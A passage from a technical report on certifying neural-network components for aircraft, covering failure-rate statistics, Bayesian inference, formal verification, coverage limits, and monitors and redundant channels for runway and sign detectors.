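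An applicant can use a beam test to support a failure rate for COTS-6, or for the separate radiation analysis that EASA usually requests, if the test covers the final chip, network and software together. To apply the result to a new network or a revised chip, the applicant would need to know which memories have error correction and where the weights and intermediate results are stored. Only the vendor can disclose this, and without this information the applicant may have to pay for another beam test after each significant change.

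### Measuring a sealed product

A sealed smart camera allows fewer of these measurements. The buyer can time the camera's response to a flash of light, but can't run stress programs on the chip or see which other tasks it is running. The buyer also can't feed in the same pixels twice, because each exposure contains different noise, so a small change in the output could come from the sensor or the arithmetic.

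A beam test works better, since the whole camera fits in the beam and the buyer can watch the reported runway position. But the beam would also hit the sensor and other electronics, so the buyer could not tell whether they or the accelerator had caused an error. Before signing the contract, the buyer can ask for a maintenance port that accepts stored images and reports the software version, which would make the timing and repeatability tests possible without revealing the camera's design.

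## Testing and formal proof of what the network does

Even when a chip runs a network correctly and on time, the network can mistake a river for a runway. ML-OBJ-1, the proposed objective on undetected misleading errors, requires the applicant to estimate the probability of such mistakes. The applicant can test the network on many landing approaches and infer an upper limit on its error rate. The applicant can also prove mathematically that the network never makes certain errors, but only for inputs and errors that engineers can describe in a formula.

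### What a test without failures supports

Let *p* be the unknown probability that the runway detector gives a misleading position at some point during an approach. If the test approaches are independent, the probability of completing *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As with hours of service, the 95% limit on *p* after a test with no failures is the value that brings this probability down to 5%:

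(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

The applicant needs 300,000 approaches without a failure to support a claim of one misleading approach in 100,000. A hundred aircraft each landing six times a day would complete them in 500 days, so an airline could collect this evidence in shadow operations on ordinary flights. If the detector failed once, the applicant would need about 474,000 approaches in total.

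A detector must be much better than its requirement to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in 300,000, which is three times better than required, it has only a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. At one in three million, the chance is 90%.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's concept papers also call for quantifiable bounds on how well a network generalises. The choice of bound makes a great difference. A standard formula from learning theory, for a network that engineers fixed before the test, requires

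*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

trials to bring the measured error rate within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For a margin of one in 100,000 and 95% confidence, that is about 18 billion approaches. The formula is so demanding because it holds for every error rate, including rates near one half, where chance variation is greatest. The zero-failure limit needs far fewer trials because it applies only when the test shows no failures.

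Under ML-OBJ-1, only the errors that nothing else in the aircraft catches count. The applicant can test the detector together with its checks and count the errors that get through, or estimate separately how often the detector errs and how often the checks catch its errors. Separate estimates may not reduce the testing much, because a good detector makes few errors on which to test the checks. To support a claim that a check catches 99% of errors, engineers need about 300 errors in a row that it catches. A detector that errs on one image in 10,000 would have to process about three million images to produce them. Engineers could create errors artificially, but would then have to show that real errors are as easy to catch.

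### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

If an undetected error could destroy the aircraft, the allowed failure rate is about one per billion flight hours, and a test would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate. One aircraft flying continuously would take about 340,000 years to complete the test. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years.

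Butler and Finelli drew the general conclusion for conventional software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar one in the same year by asking what an assessor should expect after a period without failures. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours of perfect operation, the probability of another *s* hours without a failure is

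*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without one, but only about one chance in a million of doing so for the next billion hours.

Aviation has managed without failure rates for conventional software because development assurance gives confidence without establishing them. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the UK Ministry of Defence, concludes that standards are unlikely to require quantification because it won't suit every piece of software, but considers it valuable for managing risk where it is suitable. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) consider probabilities more natural for machine learning, since engineers already describe its behaviour statistically. This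 is a good reason to measure a network's error rate, but a rate of one in a billion is still just as hard to establish.

Tests can therefore support a claim about a runway detector at level C, and perhaps a somewhat stronger one with a very large fleet. For a catastrophic failure condition, the applicant has to get most of its confidence from other evidence.

### Where the assumptions fail for a runway detector

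The limit of 3/*n* assumes independent trials, and video frames are not independent. At 20 images per second, a two-minute approach produces 2,400 images, so 125 approaches are enough to produce 300,000. But if wet tarmac confuses the network in one image, it will probably confuse the network a twentieth of a second later as well. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between images from the same approach. With *m* images per approach, the effective number of independent images is roughly

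total images / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ).

If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the 300,000 images are equivalent to about 250 independent ones. Even if ρ is 0.01, they are equivalent to only about 12,000. Counting each approach as one trial is safer, but 125 approaches without a failure then support only an upper limit of 2.4% on the failure rate per approach.

The 26,396 test images for GE's runway-alignment network, taken at one per second, amount to a little over seven hours on one runway. Even if they were all independent and the network had no failures on them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about one in 9,000. If the developers split the images at random, many test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, taken a second earlier or later.

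Whole approaches can be related too. A hundred landings at one airport during the same snowstorm provide less information than a hundred landings at different airports. Zhao and colleagues report a belief among researchers that dependence between successive trials has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but call for more study. For video, this belief seems too optimistic, because a network that fails on whole approaches at a time can easily process hundreds of thousands of images correctly before its first failure. One could include doubt about independence in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability* (2022) argues that a Bayesian assessment can do without the assumption of independence.

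The test approaches must also resemble those in service. Zhao and colleagues define a network's error rate as the total probability of encountering, in use, an input that the network gets wrong. Engineers call the probabilities of the different inputs in use the operational profile. If this profile changes, the error rate can change even though the weights stay the same.

Suppose the detector gives misleading output on one approach in a million in clear weather and on one in 1,000 in snow. If 1% of approaches are snowy, the overall rate is about 1.1 in 100,000. An airline in a colder country, with snow on 10% of its approaches, would have a rate of about 10 in 100,000. Applicants can avoid this by requiring the limit to hold in each condition, but they would then need 300,000 approaches in snow alone.

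Simulation can provide as many snowy approaches as needed. A hundred computers running in real time would finish 300,000 two-minute approaches in about four days. Engineers can also simulate situations too dangerous to fly. However, these tests limit only the error rate in the simulator. Forsberg and colleagues cite a finding that networks trained only on synthetic images are less accurate on real images than networks trained on real ones. Networks evidently respond to differences between the two kinds of image, so an applicant can't assume that the simulated error rate will hold in real flight. Forsberg and colleagues add that most photorealistic simulators emulate ordinary cameras, while a detector for fog or heavy snow would probably also need infrared or other sensors.

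Labelling errors distort the count of failures, and Forsberg and colleagues describe labelling as cumbersome and error-prone. If one approach in 1,000 has a wrong label, a perfect detector would appear to fail about 300 times in 300,000 approaches. Engineers would examine each apparent failure and correct the label, but they would normally not look at approaches where the label and detector agree, even though both may be wrong. If the labellers mistook a taxiway for a runway and also labelled the training images, the detector may have learned their mistake.

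Independent reviewers could look for such hidden errors by checking a random sample of the agreements. By the same statistics, 3,000 checks without an error would only support a claim that the hidden error rate is below one in 1,000, far short of the one in 100,000 to be claimed. The applicant would do better to replace human labels with satellite positioning and a survey of the airport where it can.

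The limit is also invalid if someone chose the network because it did well on the test images. A detector whose true failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 approaches without a failure. If developers try 20 such detectors and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will complete them all without a failure. The developers would then present a detector that passed by chance as meeting the limit with 95% confidence.

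When the number of candidates is fixed in advance, the applicant can compensate with a longer test. For 20 candidates, the test needs about 6/*p* approaches (600,000) instead of 3/*p*. There is no such simple correction if developers look at the failures, retrain the network and test it again on the same approaches. They need new data after every attempt, so a failed 500-day test has to be repeated with new approaches.

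Buyers can also make the mistake of using their test set to choose a product. If an applicant tries smart cameras from ten suppliers on one set of approaches and picks the best, it needs a fresh set of approaches for the final claim.

### Adding what the applicant already knows

An applicant that has developed its network carefully has some reason to trust it before testing begins. Bayesian inference can account for this. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which represents their beliefs about the possible values of *p*, and updates it with the test results. But few people could justify a complete prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues warn that common defaults, such as treating all values as equally likely, add unjustified assumptions and can give dangerously optimistic results when a test shows few or no failures.

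They recommend *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs only a partial statement of prior belief. The assessor might state an upper limit on the average *p*, their confidence that *p* is below some value or even that it is zero, or a minimum probability of passing a given number of tests. Many prior distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses the least favourable one.

As an example, let the required rate *r* be one misleading approach in 100,000. Before testing, the assessor has confidence θ that *p* is no worse than ε, one in a million. The least favourable distribution puts belief θ exactly at ε, and the rest just above *r*, where the network is unacceptable but hardest to expose by testing. After *n* approaches without a failure, the confidence that the network meets its requirement is at least

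θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *r*)ⁿ].

The number of approaches needed to reach 95% depends strongly on θ:

| Confidence before the test that *p* is at most one in a million | Approaches without a failure needed for 95% confidence in one in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |

With the conservative Bayesian method, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs just over a quarter of the 300,000 approaches that the ordinary calculation requires. One who starts out 50% confident needs slightly more than 300,000. The ordinary method's 95% figure limits how often such tests would pass an unacceptable network, while the Bayesian figure is the assessor's confidence in the particular network.

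The method doesn't make testing practical for catastrophic failures. If the required failure rate is one in a billion hours and the assessor is 90% confident of one in ten billion, the test still takes about 830 million hours.

The prior confidence has to come from evidence about how the developers made the network. Zhao and colleagues divide the error rate into three parts, so that each can be linked to a stage of development:

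- The Bayes error is the part that no classifier could avoid, for example because two people would label the same blurred image differently. Developers estimate it when they define the task and prepare the data.
- The approximation error arises if even the best network of the chosen design falls short of the best possible classifier. Developers reduce it by choosing a suitable design.
- The estimation error arises because training doesn't find the best network of that design. Developers reduce it with better training.

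In their safety argument, evidence from development gives initial confidence that the error rate is below some limit, and data from tests or operation then increase that confidence. A system without enough evidence could enter service under restrictions, which the operator relaxes as more evidence comes in. For example, a runway detector might at first be used only for daylight approaches to a few airports.

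The division shows where to look for evidence, but it doesn't provide a way to convert good data preparation and careful training into a figure such as 90%. In the example, raising that figure from 80% to 90% halves the test and saves 90,000 approaches, so the applicant has an obvious interest in believing the higher number. The authority would therefore need to agree on the prior confidence before the test, and should be sceptical of any value that the applicant can't link to specific evidence.

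An applicant with a bought processor has its own development records to base this confidence on. The buyer of a network that comes without its records, or of a sealed product, has little reason to choose any particular θ. If θ is zero, the formula gives zero confidence however long the test lasts, so the buyer has to use the ordinary limit of 3/*n*. The buyer can't avoid this by counting its own test results twice, first as prior knowledge and then as new evidence.

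A buyer that can run the network on images it chooses can test how reliable the network is on inputs close to each one. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine such results with the operational profile. In outline, they divide the inputs into small cells in which the right answer should be the same, estimate the share of wrong answers in each cell, and weight that share by how often inputs from the cell occur. Their method works with any kind of trained classifier, and they tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. The method can make better use of each test image, but the buyer must still know the operational profile. A detector that outputs coordinates would also need a rule for which errors count as wrong.

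### Proving a property for every nearby image

Testing covers one input at a time, while a formal proof can cover infinitely many. Take a single neuron that computes 3*a* − *b* and replaces a negative result with zero. If *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.2 and 0.4, the result lies between

3 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.8 and 3 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.6.

This proves that the neuron's output never exceeds 1.6 for any values in those ranges, without running a single test.

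For a whole network, engineers write the property as a formula and leave the search to a program called a solver. GE's network receives 128 pixels with values from 0 to 1 and estimates the aircraft's distance *d* from the centre line. A useful property for a particular image *x* could be that small changes in brightness never move the estimate by more than half a metre:

if |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ 0.02 for each of the 128 pixels, then |*d*(*x*′) − *d*(*x*)| ≤ 0.5 m.

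A solver such as Marabou looks for an image *x*′ that breaks this rule. The network's creators kept the network so small for use with Marabou. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it has found such an image, which engineers can then run through the network to confirm the problem. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such image exists, so the property is proved. The solver may also run out of time without an answer.

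The search is hard because of the neurons that replace negative values with zero. Each behaves in one of two ways, depending on the sign of its input. If all 32 neurons in the inner layers of GE's network are of this type, there are up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. A solver can skip most of these by calculating ranges, as in the example above, and excluding signs that can't occur. Larger networks and wider ranges leave more combinations to check. Dong and colleagues say the main limitation of such solvers is that they scale poorly with the size of the network and its input.

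Researchers now work on verifying networks with far more than 2,256 weights. In 2022, the benchmarks of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, already included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The number of weights is a poor guide to what an applicant could prove about a runway detector, because the difficulty also depends on how many pixels may change and by how much. A proof for a very large network may cover changes to only a few pixels.

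Even a successful proof establishes only a narrow claim. The property above compares the estimate for an altered image with the estimate for the original. If the network is already wrong by three metres on the original, the proof shows that it stays wrong on similar images. The applicant therefore also has to test the network on the original image, for which the true position is known. The proof is also limited to changes of at most 0.02 per pixel, which covers slight noise, but a shadow across the runway or a camera tilted by a few degrees changes many pixels by much more.

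Engineers would like to prove that the detector finds the runway in every image that contains one, but they can't state this property formally because nobody has a formula for which images contain a runway. They can state local properties around individual images, but proving these for 300,000 images still leaves almost all other images uncovered.

Formal verification is much better suited to networks with a few meaningful inputs. For the small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, engineers could try to prove that it never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, for any weight, temperature or wind in its operating range. Such a proof would be stronger than any test because it would cover that whole range.

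A proof also can't directly supply the probability that ML-OBJ-1 requires. Dong and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer about the worst case is often less useful than the share of nearby inputs on which the network fails. One bad image among billions of variants makes a property false, although the aircraft may never encounter it. They also consider it unrealistic to expect perfect robustness from a whole network. Their argument is convincing for random disturbances, but less so if someone might deliberately paint a misleading pattern beside the runway, because an attacker would look for a rare image that barely affects the average failure rate.

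Proof is probably most useful in an argument for a runway detector when it supports specific premises. For each image in a representative sample, a proof could show that sensor noise within a stated limit doesn't move the estimated position too far. The applicant could then leave that kind of noise out of its flight tests and focus them on snow, shadows and unfamiliar airports.

### From the verified model to the chip

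A solver usually analyses the network as its developers trained it, while the accelerator may run a converted version with slightly different outputs. The applicant can close this gap by leaving a margin in the proof. Suppose the solver proves that the original network's estimate moves by at most 0.40 metres, and the converted network never differs from the original by more than 0.05 metres on any image in the same range. The converted network's estimate can then move by at most

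0.05 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.50 metres.

This works only if the 0.05 is also proved for every image in the range. The largest difference engineers observed in 10,000 images isn't enough, because the proof was meant to cover the images nobody tested.

Engineers can instead give the solver an exact description of the converted network. This is more promising for 8-bit integers than for floating-point numbers, since integer additions give the same result in any order. But the description also has to include how the chip scales and rounds each layer's result and how it handles sums that are too large. A vendor that keeps its library secret may not disclose these details, and a new version could change them. Engineers can test the description by comparing its outputs with the chip's on the test images, which provides some evidence that it is correct but does not prove it.

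The applicant also has to trust the solver. If the solver reports an image on which the network fails, anyone can check the result by running the network on that image. A report that no such image exists is harder to check, and could be the result of an error in the solver. Some solvers can write out their proof so that a simpler program can verify it, and an authority has good reason to prefer these solvers.

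### Why code coverage reveals little about a network

For conventional software, DO-178C requires developers to measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. Untested code often indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that shouldn't be there.

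A network's logic is in its weights, while the code that runs it is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions. Every image passes through the same loop and uses nearly all the weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can give 100% code coverage. An engineer could replace the trained weights with random numbers and get the same coverage from a network that finds no runways.

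Coverage is still useful for the program around the network. It can reveal an error-handling routine that no test has reached, or a function in the library that the detector doesn't need. The applicant normally needs the source code to measure coverage, so a vendor library delivered in compiled form is again a problem.

Researchers have proposed other measures, some of which guide a program to generate new test images. Dong and colleagues distinguish this kind of testing, which aims to find as many failures as possible, from testing that assesses reliability. Engineers need both, but they can't calculate reliability from the results of the first, because the program doesn't draw its images from the operational profile. If it searches for difficult images and finds 50 errors in 10,000, the error rate in service may be far below 0.5%. If it finds no errors, the limit of 3/*n* still doesn't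 apply.

Coverage of operating conditions is more meaningful. Five kinds of light, six of weather, ten distances, five approach angles and four runway surfaces give 6,000 combinations. An applicant can check whether its test set contains every combination, and will probably find some missing, such as an icy runway at dusk. But 300,000 independent trials spread evenly over the combinations leave only 50 for each, and 50 trials without a failure support an upper limit of only 6% on the failure rate for that combination. Full coverage is therefore useful for finding gaps in the data, but it is weak evidence of reliability in any one combination.

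### What NASA and the FAA have concluded

No single method provides enough evidence, and reports from NASA and the FAA reflect this. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, sets out the evidence an applicant needs for a fixed network trained on labelled data. The applicant should show that the component contributes correctly to the system's functions and doesn't contribute to failure conditions of the aircraft. For the network itself, this means showing that it generalises to new inputs and withstands disturbances. The data have to be representative, relevant, complete and accurate.

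They also want evidence that the network performs as required during development, once finished, and in the executable form made from it. At least in principle, this addresses the gap between a verified model and what runs on the chip. They list both formal methods and coverage, but their coverage includes how well the data and the network's inputs cover the requirements.

The study doesn't address how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. An applicant could use it to check that a plan includes tests on independent data, robustness analysis and checks of the converted network, but not to decide whether the plan needs 10,000 or 300,000 approaches. Agogino and colleagues intended to cover this in a later revision. In its slides, the wider NASA research programme also declared a goal of defining what counts as sufficient scientific evidence for a safety claim (NASA (2024)).

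The FAA published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* in June 2026, although the project behind it ended in September 2024. The report evaluates current verification methods and finds that better ones are needed to manage the uncertainty in networks. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and more research, particularly on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The project also studied run-time assurance, in which other equipment supervises the network during flight. This emphasis on monitoring makes sense because an error that testing could not find before approval may still be detectable when it happens.

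### Which methods each buyer can use

Some methods need the network's weights, some need only the ability to feed it images, and some need neither. Formal verification needs the network's weights and structure, as does Prophecy, a NASA tool that infers checkable rules from the activity of neurons in the inner layers.

| Method | Bought processor | Bought network without its data | Sealed product |
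|---|---|---|---|
| Test on new approaches | Yes | Yes, with newly collected images | Yes, with the whole product |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Yes, if development records justify the prior confidence | Only if the seller shares its records | Only if the maker shares its records |
| Robustness tests with altered images | Yes | Yes | Only if the product accepts stored images |
| Formal verification of the network | Yes | Yes, if the file is readable | No |
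| Formal verification of the version on the chip | Only if the arithmetic is documented | The same | No |
| Rules inferred from inner neurons | Yes | Yes, if the file is readable | No |
| Structural coverage | For the applicant's own code; rarely for vendor libraries | The same | No |

A buyer that has a network's weights can do nearly all the technical work. Its main disadvantage is that it lacks the records that would have given it confidence in the network before starting that work.

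The buyer of a smart camera must rely almost entirely on tests of the complete product. It could show the camera recorded approaches on a screen, but a screen can't reproduce the glare of a low sun or the focus of a lens on a distant runway. Tests on real flights avoid this problem and test the sensor, chip and library together. But the results apply only to the version tested, so the supplier must not change the hardware, software or weights during a test that may last 500 days.

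## Monitors and redundant channels

Flight tests might support a failure rate of one in 100,000 approaches for a runway detector, but a catastrophic failure condition requires a far lower rate than any test can show. The applicant can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does no harm. Engineers call this architectural mitigation. It is attractive for commercial parts because the applicant needs to know how the part's output can go wrong, but not how the part works inside.

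### Containing a doubtful part

An applicant can protect the aircraft from the runway detector's errors at several points:

- An input filter rejects images that are too unlike those on which the network has proved reliable.
- An output check compares the result with independent information, such as the surveyed position of the runway.
- Dissimilar channels do the same job in different ways, and a comparator or voter passes on only results that agree.
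- A limit on authority restricts what the output can do. For example, the guidance equipment might never move the flight path by more than ten metres because of the detector, however large the computed correction.

Monitors and redundant channels can lower the assurance level that the network and its chip have to meet. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes two patterns long used in aviation. One is an active monitor, a simple device that checks a complex function and can disconnect it or mark its output invalid. If a wrong output could be catastrophic, the monitor might have to meet level A and the complex function only level C. The other pattern is a backup, which takes over when the main function fails. The systems standard lets a level A main function have a level C backup. For a neural network, the levels could be reversed, with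 the network at level C and the backup at level A.

A lower level removes a lot of the work of certifying an accelerator. At level C, the applicant doesn't have to meet COTS-8 (altered critical settings), judge the chip's maturity, or show that unused functions can't compromise the ones in use. At level D, none of the eight COTS objectives applies, so the applicant would not need the secret fault lists and manuals for meeting them.

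The two patterns protect against different failures. An active monitor turns a wrong output into a missing one, which helps only if the aircraft can do without the output for a while. A backup covers missing outputs, but something must first detect that the main function has failed. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that perception systems based on neural networks can diagnose their own failures.

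Limiting a component's authority instead makes its worst failure less severe. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel consider three uses of a network that finds airport signs in camera images. They assign level D if the system only reads the signs out to the pilot, and level C if it can also brake the aircraft, but only during taxiing and with the pilot able to override it. A system that guides a fully autonomous aircraft needs level A or B.

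### A runway detector surrounded by monitors

In their 2020 sketch of a runway detector, Forsberg and colleagues combine several protections around one main network:

| Component | What it is meant to deal with |
|---|---|
| Cameras for visible light, short-wave infrared and long-wave infrared | Snow, fog and heavy rain, which no single type of camera can penetrate |
| Uncertainty detector, with its own monitor | False and missed detections |
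| Small network that watches the main one | Transient hardware faults |
| History monitor | Results that don't fit the objects found in earlier images |
| Safety monitor without a neural network | A runway position that doesn't match the perspective lines of the runway's edges |
| Redundant system | Faults that affect the whole channel alike |

The uncertainty detector is needed because a network can be very confident about an image unlike any in its training data. The detector could be a Bayesian network, which estimates both a result and its uncertainty. Forsberg and colleagues cite a comparison in which every method of this kind did better than the main network's own confidence score, but none was best overall. The more cautious methods rejected more false results but also more correct ones.

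For hardware faults, the usual remedy is to run three copies of the network and take a vote, but this typically takes too much power and computing capacity. A small second network can instead check the large one for abnormal results. Other researchers have tried this successfully on road signs, with a monitor small enough to run in triplicate.

The sketch also has the main network load a new configuration near the ground, where its task changes from finding the runway to finding obstacles. The applicant would need evidence for both configurations and for the switch between them. The unit that merges the three camera images is another weak point, because an error there could corrupt the network's input even if all three cameras work correctly.

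Forsberg and colleagues claim no assurance level for the design and report no test results. They conclude that a real safety-critical implementation would be "extremely difficult", partly because of the network's intended function and partly because of the monitors. In their view, only the most valuable uses of neural networks justify the effort.

### Two networks that have to agree

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, went further and built the central parts of a two-channel system. It is the version of the sign reader that can warn the pilot or brake the aircraft, so it has to meet level C. The design has four main components:

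- A forward-facing camera supplies the images.
- YOLOv2, a fast network with a 19-layer core, runs in MATLAB. Its training images come from the flight simulator FlightGear.
- Faster R-CNN, a two-stage network with a 50-layer core, runs in Python. Its training images come from another simulator, X-Plane, and a different person developed it.
- A safety monitor compares the two results and marks the output invalid if they differ too much.

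A wrong sign gets through only if both networks make a similar mistake. The designers therefore assign level D to each network and claim level C for the whole system. They had justified this reduction in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022).

A neural network is easier to certify at level D. The workflow in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) treats the trained network as low-level software requirements, and DO-178C has no objectives for those at level D. The applicant doesn't have to trace the weights to anything or measure code coverage.

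These objectives apply again at level C. The study examines 23 of them and reports meeting 14 directly and covering four by testing the networks as models instead of as installed code. It uses the architecture to justify the other five, but its detailed table gives this justification for only four. The fifth seems to be an analysis of how software components exchange data and control, which was outside the study's scope.

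The objectives justified by the architecture include tracing the network to its requirements and measuring how well the tests cover its code. Adding a second network does not meet either objective for the first. It makes an undiscovered error in the first network less dangerous, but only if the second network does not have the same error. An authority would have to accept this reduction in risk in place of meeting the objectives.

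The monitor requires both networks to report the same class of sign and to draw overlapping boxes around it. It measures overlap by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. The designers set the minimum at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size still pass if one is shifted sideways by half its width. The study gives no safe limit for errors in the sign's position, so readers can't judge whether this tolerance is strict enough. The statistics behind the threshold also contain an error. They give the overlap a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but values between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 0.47.

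Faster R-CNN reached an average precision of 100% on its test images. The claim for level C depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, which the study doesn't report. About 150 of the FlightGear images were for testing, so even if the networks shared no mistakes on them, the result would support only an upper limit of 2% on that rate.

Comparing two networks' outputs can also make a warning system worse. If one network detects a no-entry sign and the other misses it, the monitor marks the output invalid and the system can't brake for the sign, even though a system using only the first network would have stopped the aircraft.

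### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that each of three channels gives a wrong output for one image in 1,000. The three channels form three pairs. If their errors are independent, the probability that two channels err on the same image is about

3 × 0.001² = 0.000003.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's errors have a cause that affects all three channels. These shared errors alone have a probability of

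0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.

The remaining, independent errors add 3 × 0.0009², or about 0.000002, so the total is still about 0.0001, more than 30 times the figure for independent channels.

| Share of errors common to all channels | Probability that at least two channels err together | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000003 | 330 times |
| 1% | 0.000013 | 77 times |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 10 times |
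| 50% | 0.0005 | 2 times |
| All | 0.001 | None |

Once the channels share more than about 0.3% of their errors, the shared errors make up most of the total, and improving each channel helps less. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce the system's error probability by a factor of 100 if the channels were independent, but only by a factor of ten if they shared a tenth of their errors. Adding a fourth channel with the same weakness would not reduce the shared errors.

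The true difference is probably larger than the table shows. Independent errors often point in different directions. If one channel places the runway too far left and another places it too far right, a voter can detect the conflict. A common cause is more likely to push both channels the same way, so that they agree on the wrong position.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives some idea of realistic values, based on a NASA-funded experiment from the 1980s with missile-detection programs. On average, a pair of diverse programs failed 10 to 100 times less often than a single program. In the simple model used here, this corresponds to each program sharing 1% to 10% of its errors with the other. This gain is useful, but it would still leave a network that errs once in 1,000 images far from one error in a billion. The programs were conventional,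 and neural networks may share more or fewer of their errors.

### What the channels have in common

The share of common errors depends on what the channels have in common:

| What the channels share | Error they can make together |
|---|---|
| The camera | Glare or a dirty lens spoils every channel's image |
| The network | Every learned mistake, if the images are the same or very similar |
| The training data | Mistakes that come from gaps or wrong labels, such as taking a frozen river for a runway |
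| The data requirements | Mistakes in conditions that nobody thought to include |
| The chip or its library | The same design flaw or software error corrupts every result |

Three copies of one network, running on three identical chips and fed by one camera, would protect against little except random hardware faults, which seldom hit two chips in the same way at the same moment. The copies would share close to 100% of their learned errors. Three cameras in different places would supply different images, so the network may err on one view and not on another. But if its training images included no snow, it may fail on all three views when it snows.

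By this measure the Runway Sign Classifier is fairly diverse, with different networks, simulators, programming languages and developers. But both networks depend on the same camera view, and the same set of requirements specifies the airports, weather and distances for both datasets. The requirements also call for dissimilar electronic hardware, but the networks were not installed on aircraft hardware, so the study provides no evidence on this point.

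An applicant could use accelerators from different manufacturers in the channels, but this doesn't entirely remove the problem of vendor secrecy, even if each chip is only at level D. The system safety assessment relies on the chips failing independently, and an applicant who knows nothing about their design can't rule out that both contain the same licensed circuit or use the same mathematical library. To show independence, the applicant therefore needs some of the documents that level D doesn't require for the chip itself.

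Buyers of finished networks are in a similar position. Two smart cameras from different makers may contain the same chip and run networks first trained on the same public photographs. A buyer can test both cameras on the same approaches and count how often they fail together. But to claim that fewer than 1% of one camera's errors also affect the other, the buyer would again need about 300 errors from the first camera, none of which the other camera shared.

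Published methods don't fill this gap either. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says that the independence of redundant machine-learning solutions is difficult to demonstrate, and that even estimating how far dissimilar solutions prevent common failures is a challenge. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, found no method for identifying common-cause failures or defending against them. It gives the example of DeepXplore, a tool that looks for test cases by comparing several networks. The tool can't generate a test case in which a sensor failure makes all the networks misclassify an image in the same way.

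### When the GE channels agree on a wrong value

GE's runway-alignment system, which assumes level A, has three cameras and three perception units so that the flight management system can catch a wrong estimate from one of them. Paul and colleagues require an alert when the inputs from all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. On a strict reading, each unit has to disagree with both others:

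| Estimates from the three units | Does the alert sound? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| All three differ for ten cycles | Yes | The failure becomes known, after a delay |
| All three differ for nine cycles, then two agree | No | The count starts again |
| Two correct, one wrong | No | A majority vote would choose the correct value |
| Two wrong in the same way, one correct | No | A majority vote would choose the wrong value |
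| All three wrong in the same way | No | The aircraft steers by the wrong value |

The alert thus misses the case that led to the requirement, in which one network gives a wrong estimate for an ordinary image. A majority vote could handle this case, but none of the listed requirements includes one. On a looser reading, the alert would sound whenever the three units fail to agree, even if only one differs. It still would not sound if all three were wrong in the same way.

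If all three units run the network trained on the simulated runway, a patch of wet tarmac that looks like a centre line could realistically shift all three estimates to the same side. With the figures above, one image in 10,000 would then produce a wrong majority, rather than three in a million. Both rates are far too high for a failure classed as catastrophic, although the system could tolerate isolated wrong images if the aircraft responds slowly.

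Ten cycles may also be too long. The requirement doesn't give the length of a cycle. At 20 cycles per second, the alert would come after half a second, but at one per second, the rate at which the training images were taken, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second would cover up to 500 metres before the alert. In the scenario without a human, an alert is not enough, and the system would need a safe response, such as braking while another sensor keeps the aircraft straight.

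Paul and colleagues describe the redundancy as a simple notional example, and it does not show that this particular requirement would protect the aircraft.

### Does the monitor inherit the burden?

A monitor helps only if the applicant can show that it works. If this is as hard as getting the network approved, adding the monitor does not make certification easier.

Fenn and colleagues warn that a simple range check may not be enough to tell whether a network's output is safe, and that a more capable monitor is more complex and harder to verify. A range check can catch an altitude of minus 5,000 metres, but it can miss a runway position 20 metres to the left of the true one because that position looks plausible. Forsberg and colleagues found that many of the best proposals for detecting errors in a large network use another, smaller network. That network also needs training data, tests and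 protection against hardware faults.

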